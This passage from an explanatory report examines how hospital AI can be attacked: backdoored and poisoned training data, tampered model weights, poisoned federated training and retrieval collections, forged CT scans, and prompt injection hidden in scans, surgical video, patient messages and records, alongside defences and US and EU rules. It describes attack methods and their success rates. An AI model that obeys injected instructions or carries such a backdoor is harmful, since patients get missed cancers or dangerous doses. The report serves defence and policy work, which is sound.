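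A hospital that tests the tool on 1,000 scans could get any result from about 93.6% to 96.4% by chance, which would hide a drop of a tenth of a percentage point. Even a test on 200,000 scans would detect that drop only about half the time.

The test might also contain no affected scans. If the attacker picks a signal that never occurs naturally and adds it later to certain patients' images, the tool will do exactly as well as before on the hospital's old scans. The hospital could detect the tampering with just 20 scans that contained the signal, because a sound tool would get about 19 right and the altered one none, but only the attacker knows what the signal is. Most US hospitals with predictive AI say they check at least some of their models for accuracy, but a backdoored model could easily pass.

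Abtahi and colleagues point out that radiology technicians, laboratory staff and data analysts can add training examples in their normal work, so they could plant a backdoor without unusual access. A ransomware intruder who controlled the image archive could also add examples, but they would affect a model only if someone later trained it on that archive. Changes to this year's scans can't poison a finished scan reader that a hospital bought last year unless the supplier or the hospital retrains it on them.

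### Changing a stored model

An attacker can also alter a model after training. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) shows that changing about 1.1% of a language model's weights can plant a false medical fact in it. In tests with 1,025 false statements, the altered models repeated the false fact even when the researchers reworded the question, and built on it in longer answers. The changes did not affect how well the models predicted text in general, a standard measure of quality.

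The method often failed, though. In a test based on questions from the US medical licensing exam, an altered version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 gave a different answer from the original only 36% of the time.

To tamper with a model inside a hospital, an attacker needs permission to change the model's file. An intruder who can encrypt a file can generally also replace it, so the access gained in a typical ransomware attack would often be enough to alter a model on the hospital's own server. If the supplier runs the model, the intruder would have to break into the supplier's systems instead.

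To alter a model usefully, an attacker needs permission to change it, an understanding of how it works, and the ability to produce a version that still runs. A ransomware gang, by contrast, can encrypt any file without knowing what it is for. A less skilled attacker might change a setting instead, such as the score at which the tool raises an alert. That requires little knowledge of AI, but it would be easier to discover because it would affect many patients at once.

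Some hospitals could install an altered model themselves. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that privacy rules often lead health organisations to run open models on their own machines. Developers download these models from public sites such as Hugging Face, where an attacker could post a tampered copy. Training the model further may not remove a backdoor. Goh and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived the main kinds of safety training.

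### Updates and training shared between hospitals

Most models change after installation, because the supplier sends new versions or the hospital trains the model further on its own cases. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that further training on poisoned samples could manipulate both open and proprietary models on medical tasks. Goh and colleagues describe another experiment in which 100 poisoned examples added during further training were enough to bias a model's answers whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

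Abtahi and colleagues assume that a hospital adapting a language model might use only 1,000 to 5,000 examples. Poisoned examples would then make up a much larger share than in the original training, but staff could read through 5,000 examples, which nobody could do with 100 billion tokens. A ransomware intruder could probably reach these examples if they were on the hospital's network. An attacker would need to get into the supplier's systems to send out a false update, which could then reach every customer, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did.

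Federated learning also lets hospitals train a model together without pooling patient records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own cases and sends only the changes in the weights to a central computer, which combines them. In simulations, one malicious participant used 250 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor that worked at least 60% of the time.

Abtahi and colleagues imagine 50 hospitals that contribute 20,000 examples each. If 250 of one hospital's examples are poisoned, they make up 1.25% of its data but 0.025% of the total. The other 49 hospitals can't inspect them, because the arrangement is designed to keep records private. The central computer can discard or limit changes that look unusual, but in some studies attackers kept their changes within the normal range.

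An intruder at the worst-defended hospital could therefore, in principle, corrupt a model that all 50 use. This matters for the European Health Data Space, which Abtahi and colleagues describe as linking health data from 27 countries through federated learning. The European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the measures implementing the Space, so it can still set security requirements for shared training.

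### Documents that a model looks up

Many medical language models search a collection of documents before they answer, then use the entries that best match the question to write their reply. This usually makes the answers more accurate, but it also lets anyone who can add to the collection influence the answers.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with collections of medical images paired with text. They added 40 false entries, less than 1% of each collection. They altered the images very slightly so that the search program would pick them for many different questions. Models tend to detect and correct obvious medical errors, so the researchers also rewrote the text to be wrong but believable, for example by making a serious finding sound less urgent.

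Performance fell by an average of 8.78% across five models, but the drop varied a lot from test to test. The table shows some of GPT-5's results, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The last column has two figures because the researchers used two search programs.

| Test of GPT-5 | No collection | Clean collection | Poisoned collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, yes-or-no questions (first set) | 88.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 and 93.5 |
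| Chest X-rays, yes-or-no questions (second set) | 61.3 | 73.2 | 63.5 and 66.7 |
| Chest X-rays, multiple choice (second set) | 74.7 | 81.2 | 70.3 and 72.3 |
| Classifying tissue slides | 45.4 | 92.0 | 77.4 and 68.6 |

On the tissue slides, GPT-5 did far better with a poisoned collection than with none, but in the multiple-choice test it would have done better without looking anything up. The averages also include questions that didn't bring up a false entry. When a question did bring one up, an older model, GPT-4o, classified tissue slides no better than by guessing.

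The attacker must be able to add entries and have a sample of similar material, which Yang and colleagues think one could collect by using the system. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or to doctors' questions. Three simple filters, which removed odd or repetitive entries and images that didn't match their text, made little difference. When the researchers raised the poisoned share to 8%, nearly every question brought up a false entry.

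The study covers only flat images such as X-rays and tissue slides, so it doesn't show whether the method works with CT or MRI scans. All five models are older than the best ones now on sale. In the main test, the models looked up only one entry per question. A system that looked up several might spot the contradiction, but it would also be more likely to find a false entry.

An earlier experiment needed much heavier poisoning. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, assumed that false pairs of images and reports entered the collection through its regular updates. With 35% poisoning, the F1 score, which reflects both missed findings and false alarms, fell from 58.0 to 47.1 for the medical model LLaVA-Med. False images alone didn't lower it. A hospital would be much more likely to notice errors in a third of its collection than 40 subtle entries.

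Of the four targets, reference documents are probably the easiest for a ransomware intruder to alter. If the documents are on the hospital's network, an intruder who can edit files there can change the dose in a treatment guideline without understanding how the model works. Staff who read the guideline themselves would also see the false dose, which is dangerous but makes it more likely that someone will catch the error.

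### From experiments to real hospitals

All of this evidence comes from experiments and simulations. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight ways someone might poison hospital AI, but call them "not documented incidents". In one scenario, 200 to 500 people pose as patients for a year or more and give scripted symptoms, so that models trained on the records learn a false pattern. The researchers rate their confidence in this scenario as low.

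They also estimate that a poisoning attack would typically go undetected for 6 to 12 months. They had no real cases to measure, so they judged this from how hospitals work. If the estimate is even roughly right, a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that tampering is rare.

A better reason for doubt is motive, since a ransomware gang would earn nothing by secretly altering a model that reads scans. Han and colleagues suggest that a drug company might want a model to favour its product, and that a hostile government might want to do harm, but neither is the kind of attacker in the ransomware records. A gang could still claim, truthfully or not, that it had altered a hospital's AI and demand money to reveal how. A hospital that couldn't check its models would have to switch them off or risk using them.

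The first half of the premise therefore holds as a claim about what attackers can do. The access gained in past ransomware attacks would often have been enough to tamper with models and documents on a hospital's own servers. Nobody has measured how likely such tampering is, so there is no basis for an annual risk estimate like the one for outages.

### Defences and their limits

The most direct protection for a stored model is a digital signature. The supplier uses a secret key to produce a code that matches only that file, and the hospital's server checks the code before it loads the model. If an intruder has changed even a single weight, the check fails. A signature shows only that the file is the one the supplier signed, so it can't reveal whether the supplier trained the model on poisoned data. It also doesn't cover reference documents or local settings unless someone signs those too.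 An intruder with an administrator's account may be able to turn the check off, so it's safer to run a second check from a separate machine.

Records of where training data came from help guard against poisoning before the model reaches the hospital. Goh and colleagues want developers to document their sources and how they filtered them, and hospital security teams to verify this before installation. If a source later turns out to be bad, the records show which models were trained on it. But they can't reveal a false example that an authorised employee added in the normal way, because its record would look genuine.

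Hospitals can also hold back a set of test cases that neither the supplier nor an intruder can see, and run the model on them regularly. Goh and colleagues recommend cases typical of the department that will use the model, along with specific tests for backdoors and complex problems that make the model explain its reasoning. They argue that these tests are more likely than exam questions to expose a poisoned model. If a model fails these tests after passing everything else, they advise the hospital to investigate rather than just reject it, since the failure may be a sign of a deliberate attack. Held-back cases are good at catching crude changes, such as a swapped file or a new alert threshold, but they will miss a backdoor if none of them contains the signal that triggers it.

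Monitoring a model's outputs has a similar weakness. Suppose an AI reader checks 40,000 head scans a year and flags 4,000 of them, and a backdoor makes it miss 40 bleeds. The number of flagged scans falls to 3,960, but chance could easily change it by 100. A radiologist who reads every scan would catch most of the 40 missed bleeds but might not suspect tampering, because a tool with 95% accuracy already makes about 2,000 mistakes a year.

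Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models from different suppliers on the same case and looking for patterns in their disagreements. An attacker who had poisoned one model probably wouldn't have poisoned the others, so the poisoned one would stand out. The idea is reasonable, but nobody has tested it against poisoning in a hospital. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how many false alarms it would produce or how much computing it would need. A hospital would also have to pay for several tools that do the same job.

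A hospital that finds an altered model can restore a clean copy if it has one. Its backups may not be clean, because intruders may have been in the network for weeks, as they were in Ireland. The hospital should get a fresh copy from the supplier after any serious intrusion, even if the model seems to be working. This won't help if the training data was poisoned, because the supplier's copy will have the same fault. The supplier would have to find the false examples, remove them and retrain the model, and the hospital would have to work without the tool in the meantime.

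## False images, signals and text given to clinical AI

A clean copy of a model can still give wrong answers if someone has tampered with its input. This is the other half of the argument's sixth premise. The attacker changes the scan, the sensor reading or the note without altering the model, so checking the model's signature or retesting it on held-back cases would not detect the tampering.

An adversarial input is an image, signal or text altered on purpose to make a model misread it. The change may be too small for a person to notice, or realistic enough to fool a doctor as well. Prompt injection works on language models, including those that also read images. The attacker hides instructions in the text or image, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

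### Bad data with no attacker

Most wrong inputs are not caused by attackers. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,460 adverse event reports about AI-enabled devices that the FDA received from 2015 to 2024. About 61% of the reported problems were poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negative results. Poor image quality was the most common, with 421 reports.

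Some software faults could mislead an AI model just as if an intruder had changed its data. One manufacturer recalled a diabetes app, with 126,271 affected units, because it could record the same blood glucose reading twice. Another recalled CT scanner software that could put the wrong orientation labels on images.

Unlike a broken sensor, an attacker can choose the patient and make the false data believable. A check for impossible values, such as a glucose level that triples in a minute, will catch many broken sensors but not a careful attacker.

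### False signals from connected devices

Mitra and colleagues also examined 15 AI-enabled devices and judged 11 of them vulnerable to false data from connected equipment. One reads photographs of the retina from a camera that comes with a Windows 7 computer. An intruder who controlled that computer could change a photograph before the AI received it, so securing the AI alone wouldn't prevent the attack.

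In the team's longer example, an attacker breaks into a patient's Wi-Fi router and raises the glucose readings on their way to the server of an app that calculates insulin doses. The app then recommends too much insulin, which could kill the patient. A doctor might not see the readings first.

The researchers matched the devices to published flaws and known attacks on similar models but didn't break into any of the devices. Some of the flaws require local access to exploit. The 11 out of 15 is therefore a count of plausible routes and can't be used as a success rate. The 15 devices were also hand-picked, so they are weak evidence about the other thousand or more on the FDA's list.

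### Changes too small to see

Researchers began to take this threat to medical AI seriously around 2018. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three AI models to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma from images, and fooled all three.

In the method they used for invisible changes, the attacker calculates whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the model's error. The attacker then adjusts every pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that increases the error, trims any total change that exceeds a set limit, and repeats the process. No pixel changes much, so the picture looks the same to a person, but the changes all work together to increase the model's error.

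In an example that Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues gave in *Science* in 2019, a model was more than 99% confident that a mole was benign. After a deliberate change to the image, it was 100% confident that the same mole was malignant. Random noise would almost never have this effect, so a model can cope well with ordinary blur and grain and still be easy to fool on purpose.

The attacks also worked without inside knowledge of the model. The 2018 paper argues that medicine is an unusually easy target, because hospitals take images in standard positions and developers tend to build on the same few base models. An attack designed on one model may therefore work on another.

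An attacker can sometimes change a program's output without adding anything false. In a hypothetical example from the *Science* article, a doctor writes "lumbago" instead of "back pain" and "alcohol dependence" instead of "alcohol abuse", and a program changes its rating of the patient's risk of opioid abuse from high to low.

### Tumours added to and removed from scans

A radiologist would still see the right picture after changes like those made to the mole images. The Ben-Gurion team that intercepted scans in a working hospital went further and changed what the radiologist sees. In *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), the team trained software to cut a small block out of a lung scan and fill it in again, with or without a tumour, to match the surrounding tissue.

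Three radiologists and a prize-winning cancer detection program then read 80 scans. The radiologists didn't know that the team had altered 60 of them.

| Scans in the first test | Three radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour added: reader diagnosed cancer | 89 of 90 readings | 30 of 30 |
| Tumour removed: reader missed the cancer | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| Genuine cancer: reader found it | 29 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
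| Genuinely healthy: reader found no cancer | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

These counts come from the paper's detailed results. Elsewhere, the paper reports a success rate of 94% or 95.8% for removals and says the software was wrong every time. The differences don't affect the conclusion.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still accepted 60% of the added tumours as real and missed 87% of the removed ones, though another part of the paper gives 70% and 90%. Simpler forgeries, made by pasting real tumours into healthy scans, were easier to spot. One radiologist recognised all ten, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

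The study was small, the software dates from 2017, and radiologists don't normally read sets of scans that are mostly forged. But it exposes a gap in the most obvious safeguard, which is to have a radiologist read every scan. The radiologist will catch many errors made by a corrupted model, but a false scan may mislead both the radiologist and the model. Removing a tumour is probably more dangerous than adding one, because doctors would usually do a biopsy before treating an added tumour, whereas a clear scan gives them no reason to look further.

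A better defence, proposed by Finlayson and colleagues in *Science*, is to record a digital fingerprint of each scan as the scanner takes it. Like the signature on a model file, the fingerprint would reveal any later change. The DICOM format already lets a scanner sign its images, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen an image archive use the feature. Fingerprints would also help separate tampering from ordinary faults, since a badly positioned patient produces a poor scan with a valid fingerprint. They can't help if the intruder controls the scanner.

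### Instructions hidden in images and video

Forging a CT scan takes skill and special software. Prompt injection can be as simple as adding a sentence.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues gave four general-purpose models images from 18 patients with obvious, confirmed cancers. The images included CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy.

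| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Text too faint or small for a person to notice easily worked about as well as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was much less effective against the two Claude models. The researchers also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Neither helped three of the models, but the ethical instruction cut the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

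Even without an attack, these models missed too many obvious cancers for any hospital to rely on them, and newer ones have since replaced them. The study still matters because it shows that an attacker needs no access to the model. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics, sometimes on a disc, so someone could add the text before the image reaches the hospital's network.

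Later models did better on surgical video, but still made many errors when given false text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions about 100 short clips, such as whether a patient was bleeding or a needle was in view. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 80% correct. Its accuracy fell to 45% when the question included misleading text and to 50% when a false caption ran throughout the video. The other three models fell from 65–74% to 16–26%. A caption that appeared only briefly lowered accuracy less.

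False captions made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. A caption saying there was no bleeding cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 100% to 77%. A caption saying there was bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without it from 70% to 3%. Each test used only ten clips, so the exact percentages mean little. A surgeon watching the same screen would also see the bleeding and, in most versions, the caption. The danger is greater with a program that counts needles or sponges, because staff use it to catch what they have missed.

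### False text in messages and patient records

When a language model advises patients directly, no clinician checks its advice. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations in which software secretly altered the patient's message on its way to the model. It tested three small commercial models on 12 medical problems. The models made unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 conversations with the attack and 4 of 108 without it. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the model was still giving the unsafe advice two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

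The 94% success rate includes attacks that differ widely in danger. In 45 of the conversations, the attack aimed to make the model recommend red ginseng, which is mostly a poor substitute for proper treatment. Others involved opioids for a headache or thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times, while the other two models recommended it every time.

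The researchers then tried the thalidomide case on larger models with a more refined attack. The attack worked in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five attempts per model are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, but they show that a stronger model isn't necessarily safe. However, the attacker must control the patient's browser or some software between the patient and the model.

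Inside a hospital, false text is more likely to reach an AI through the patient record, which collects text from many people and systems. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one false passage to each of 591 medical exam cases and counted how often a correct answer changed to the wrong one the attacker wanted. They tested single models and groups of models that discuss a case.

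| System | Attack success, no defence | With the researchers' defence |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen model | 28.7% | 4.1% |
| Two Qwen groups of different design | 26.8% and 21.7% | 3.7% and 4.2% |
| One Llama model | 52.2% | 5.6% |
| A Llama group | 60.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion gave little protection because every member of the group had read the same false passage. Existing defences screened mainly for text that gives the model orders. They stopped such text, but a note that only claimed a specialist team's backing still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

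The new defence is based on the way doctors write notes. It separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from other people's conclusions about them. If a conclusion seems to have influenced the answer, a model checks all the conclusions against the findings alone and removes any that lack support. The system then decides again. Models that had been fooled by the false passage rejected it 84 to 89% of the time when Sakib and colleagues asked them to check it separately.

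The defence hardly affected accuracy on untouched cases. But in another test, where the false recommendations were in reference documents and the AI answered in free text, it only reduced harmful answers from 27–33% to 12–20%. It would be much weaker against an attacker who changed the findings, for instance by editing a potassium result, because it relies on them being correct. The study starts with the false text already in the record, so it can't measure how often anyone could insert it.

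### Answers that look normal

Staff may not notice when a hidden instruction has worked. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions for the model Gemma 3 in hospital discharge letters and medical images. Some were instructions to leave out the patient's disease, and others were to recommend a particular drug.

When the model left out a disease, its summary was fluent and reassuring. A second AI, which saw only the summaries, flagged 2 of 50 in one version of the letter test and 1 of 50 in another. Two doctors who reviewed a sample also flagged almost none. They seem to have judged the summaries without the original letters, much as a busy doctor with no time to read the letter would. Their result therefore doesn't show that a doctor who knows the patient would be fooled.

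The researchers then used a program that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language. The second AI read these descriptions and caught 49 and 45 of the same 50 cases, with hardly any false alarms on untouched letters. But when one disguised instruction told the model to recommend a blood pressure drug, the model obeyed in all 50 cases and the second AI caught only 7.

A hospital can use this method only if it has access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial services unless the supplier runs the monitor. Hauke and colleagues didn't test the method against an attacker trying to evade it.

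### AI agents as security auditors

Few hospitals have anyone who could run tests like these on the models they buy. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, tested whether AI agents, models that can write and run programs on their own, could do it instead. Each agent received a small clinical model, patient data and written instructions for an audit. It had to write the code, run four tests and report a Security Posture Score:

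Score = 100 × (0.35 × F + 0.25 × M + 0.20 × C + 0.20 × B)

Each letter stands for a result between 0 and 1, where 1 is best.

- F measures how well the model's accuracy holds up when someone makes small, calculated changes to its inputs.
- M measures privacy. It is low if an outsider can tell from the model's answers which patients' data it learned from.
- C measures whether predicted risks match real outcomes, so that about 70 of every 100 patients given a 70% risk have the outcome.
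- B measures how many small steps it takes to push a case over the line to the opposite answer.

One unprotected breast cancer model had 0.004 for F, 0.991 for M, 0.622 for C and 0.974 for B, which gives a score of 56.8. A version trained to resist small changes scored 90.4. Under the scheme, a score of 80 or more means ready for use, 65 to 80 means conditional approval, and below 65 means not recommended.

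Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each got the audit right in all 18 of their runs, while the older GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18. In five of its failures, GPT-4o stopped without writing a report. In another, it did all four tests correctly but added up the results to 34.8 instead of 56.8. All 54 runs cost about $47 in total.

The agents followed instructions that included an outline of each attack. The six models were simple ones that work from tables of numbers, so the results don't extend to models that read scans or to language models. None of the tests covered prompt injection or backdoors.

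Eniolade also devised the scoring scheme, and nobody else has validated it. A model with no resistance to small changes could still score 65, enough for conditional approval, if it did perfectly on the other three tests. A perfect F may mean only that the test attack was too weak. A hospital could reasonably use an agent to repeat a good audit cheaply after every update, but someone with expertise still has to decide what the audit should cover.

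### Whether attackers would bother

The argument against worrying about false inputs to clinical AI is that an intruder inside a hospital has easier ways to make money or hurt patients. The intruder can encrypt the servers for ransom, or harm a patient by deleting an allergy from the health record or changing a dose. Altering the record takes far less skill than forging a CT scan and doesn't depend on how an AI responds. If that is right, hospitals should spend their money on passwords, separated networks and backups, which help whatever the intruder intends to do.

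This argument is persuasive about ransomware gangs, though a gang could use altered scans for extortion, as it could use an altered model. Mirsky and colleagues describe an extortionist who alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones.

The argument is weaker for people who don't need to break in. The *Science* article puts medical fraud at $250 billion and describes how some doctors already choose billing codes, or exaggerate the length of an anaesthetic, to get more from insurers. If an insurer used AI to confirm that a mole was cancerous before paying for its removal, a dishonest clinic could alter the photograph. A hospital firewall would not prevent this, because the clinic owns the camera. A doctor might also deceive an algorithm for a more sympathetic reason, such as to get painkillers approved for a patient who needs them.

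There is very little evidence of real attacks. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found an advanced attack of this kind in health care, and the studies from 2025 and 2026 are all simulations or analyses. The lack of reported attacks is fairly good evidence that such extortion is rare. It is much weaker evidence that fraud or sabotage is rare, because any error that came to light would look like one of the ordinary faults in the FDA's files.

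The second half of the premise is therefore about as well supported as the first. Attackers can make a sound model give wrong answers by changing its input, and with language models this often takes little skill. No one knows how often attackers will try this in hospitals.

The balance may shift as hospitals give AI tools more power to act. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites tests, none specific to medicine, in which hidden instructions succeeded more than 60% of the time against leading models that could use several tools. The attacker only had to put text where the agent would read it, such as in an email, a web page or a database entry.

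A doctor may catch a misleading summary drafted by AI, but a program that can order drugs, cancel appointments or send messages could do harm before anyone checks what it has done. Goh and colleagues give the example of a poorly secured model with access to patient records, which a user could prompt to list everyone with HIV. An intruder might get that list without the administrator's password they would otherwise need.

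A hospital can limit this damage without solving prompt injection. It can let the tool see only the current patient's record and require a clinician to approve each order. But that approval gives little protection if the clinician sees only the tool's own summary.

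## What rules and standards require of a hospital

Hospitals already have some legal duty to restrict what an AI tool can open. US law requires them to limit patient data to people and software with approved access, so an AI tool that reads scans but can search every patient's record may be unlawful as well as risky. The argument's seventh premise is that the safeguards hospitals need are known but often missing. Laws and official standards are good evidence of which safeguards are known and how many a hospital can lawfully omit.

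### The federal security rule

The main federal requirements are in the HIPAA Security Rule, named after a 1996 law on health insurance and patient data. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule in 2003 and last changed it in 2013. It applies to hospitals, insurers and the suppliers that handle patient data for them. Those suppliers would normally include a company that runs an AI scan reader on its own servers.

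The rule lets a hospital choose most of its methods. According to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule*, the hospital must consider its size, its technology, the cost of each measure, and how likely and serious each risk is. Some instructions are "required". Others are "addressable", which means a hospital must follow them if they are reasonable in its circumstances. If they aren't, it must write down why and adopt a reasonable alternative where one exists.

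eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires a hospital to give each user a unique name or number, verify the identity of anyone seeking access, and record and examine activity on its systems. Encryption is "addressable," meaning a hospital must use it or document why it isn't reasonable and appropriate. The text doesn't mention multi-factor authentication or network separation, so a hospital could argue that a password alone is enough to verify an employee's identity.

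A hospital must also protect patient data from improper alteration, but electronic checks that nobody has altered it are only addressable. These duties cover a forged tumour in a scan, because the scan is patient data. HHS also considers patient information inside a prediction model or its training data to be protected. But the duties fit an altered model much less well, because an intruder could change its weights or alert threshold without touching any patient's information.

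The rule requires a contingency plan for outages from events such as fire, vandalism, system failure and natural disaster (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). A hospital must keep exact copies of its data, have procedures for restoring lost data, and plan how to operate in an emergency. The rule's checklist, reproduced by CustomsMobile, marks testing of these plans as addressable.

The emergency plan covers the security of patient data while the usual systems are down, so a hospital could comply without having worked out how to diagnose a stroke without those systems. Tully, one of the San Diego researchers, said at a conference in August 2026 that health security regulation focuses on the privacy of data instead of the availability of medical services, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Security Rule does list availability among its aims, but defines it as authorised people's access to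 data, which is only part of what a patient needs.

### The changes proposed in January 2025

HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposes a much more specific version of the rule. It would end the distinction between required and addressable instructions and make nearly all of them compulsory.

| Safeguard | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
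|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Not named | Required, with limited exceptions |
| Network separation | Not named | Required |
| Encryption | Addressable | Required, with limited exceptions |
| Scans for software flaws | Not named | Every 6 months |
| Simulated attacks | Not named | Every 12 months |
| Backups | Required | Required, with tests every 6 months |
| Time to restore key systems | No limit | Written procedures for restoring them within 72 hours |
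| Supplier's notice that it has activated its emergency plan | No deadline | 24 hours |
| Electronic checks for altered patient data | Addressable | Required |
| Checks for altered AI models | Not named | Not named |

The proposal would require a hospital to keep a written inventory of its technology, and HHS would expect that inventory to include AI software that handles patient data or was trained on it. The hospital's risk analysis would have to consider how much patient data each tool can access, who receives that data and who receives the tool's output. The hospital would also have to fix serious software flaws promptly. These steps are useful, and the inventory helps because a security team can't protect a server it doesn't know about. But a hospital could take all of them without ever checking that the model on its server is the one the supplier sent.

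The proposal would require hospitals to have written procedures for restoring certain systems within 72 hours, according to the HHS fact sheet. *The hospital cyber crackdown explained*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a stronger requirement, that hospitals be able to restore critical systems within that time. Of the four health systems whose 2026 outages were compared earlier, only one recovered within 72 hours, so a written plan is poor evidence that a hospital could do so.

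The backup tests should give better evidence. Hospitals would have to verify that copies are accurate and complete and that restoration worked, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Proposed Changes to the HIPAA Security Rule*. But they could do this by reviewing logs and testing a representative sample, so a hospital might pass without ever rebuilding its image archive.

The 24-hour notice would help hospitals that rely on hosted AI, because they could disconnect from an infected supplier before the attack spread. The supplier would have to report only that it had activated its emergency plan, not why. A supplier that found an altered model but kept its service running might not activate the plan. It would still have to report the intrusion under its contract, but with no federal deadline. HHS left that timing open partly because a "security incident" includes failed attempts, and a large organisation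 can have more than 1,000 an hour.

None of these changes is in force. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the department had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but now lists it as a "long-term action" with a target of July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) says that such dates are planning estimates and don't bind the department. Most of the new duties would begin 180 days after the rule took effect, so even if the department meets its target, hospitals would have until about the start of 2028 to meet them.

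The department finished a different HIPAA rule in November 2026, which speeds up patients' access to their records and sets terms for sharing data with apps (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). Headlines that month about "updated HIPAA" referred to this rule, not the security proposal.

### Voluntary goals and New York's rule

Hospitals that want a shorter list can use the Cybersecurity Performance Goals from the US health department (HHS), which describes them as voluntary, high-impact practices. The essential goals include multi-factor authentication, and the enhanced goals include network separation. HHS had already announced plans to set requirements for hospitals through Medicare and Medicaid when it published the goals in January 2024, according to Healthcare Dive's *HHS Releases Voluntary Cybersecurity Goals for the Healthcare Sector*.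 Such requirements would reach nearly every hospital, because few could survive without payments from those programmes.

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has its own voluntary goals for all critical industries. The American Hospital Association (2025) reported that CISA updated them in December 2025 and put more emphasis on managers' accountability for security.

New York has made some of these practices compulsory for general hospitals. Since 2 October 2025, each hospital has had to have a security programme based on its own risk assessment, keep audit trails, appoint a chief information security officer, and control access with multi-factor authentication or risk-based authentication, which requires more proof of identity when a login looks unusual. Nixon Peabody's *New York cybersecurity regulations for general hospitals take effect October 2, 2025* (2025) sets out these duties.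 Anyone connecting to the hospital's internal network from outside must use multi-factor authentication, according to Healthcare Innovation's *N.Y. Hospital Cybersecurity Regulations Go Into Effect Oct. 2*.

That requirement is well chosen because it targets the weakness that let attackers into Change Healthcare. An AI supplier's technicians also connect from outside, so the requirement should cover one of the main new routes that AI opens into a hospital.

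### What binds the manufacturer

A hospital can't install multi-factor authentication on a scanner that doesn't support it, so some duties fall on the companies that make devices and AI tools.

Since 2023, US law has required a manufacturer seeking authorisation for a new internet-capable medical device to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, to supply updates, and to list the device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks these. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, the FDA also asked manufacturers to consider data poisoning, model theft, and inputs designed to cause errors.

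The 2023 law applies to new applications for authorisation, so it doesn't help a hospital with a 12-year-old CT scanner unless the manufacturer seeks authorisation for a modified version. It also doesn't cover AI that isn't legally a medical device, such as billing models and most programs that only draft notes. For those, the hospital has to get security promises in its contract.

The proposed HIPAA rule accounts for old equipment by allowing exceptions to its encryption and multi-factor authentication requirements for some FDA-authorised devices. The hospital may then have to make up for the device's limits in another way, for example by isolating it. HHS couldn't estimate what this would cost because it had no reliable data on how many old devices are in use.

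Makers of health record software have separate duties under a federal certification programme. Earlier rules required them to explain how certain predictive tools were designed, trained and tested. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that HHS relaxed the programme in October 2026, though by less than it had proposed. Even a complete description of how a model was trained would not show whether someone had altered it since.

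### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering tampering. It classes many AI medical devices as high-risk and requires their makers to take suitable measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Hospitals that use these devices have lighter duties. They must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the devices, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. The logs could help investigators trace an altered result, but the Act doesn't require hospitals to run their own tests for changes to the model.

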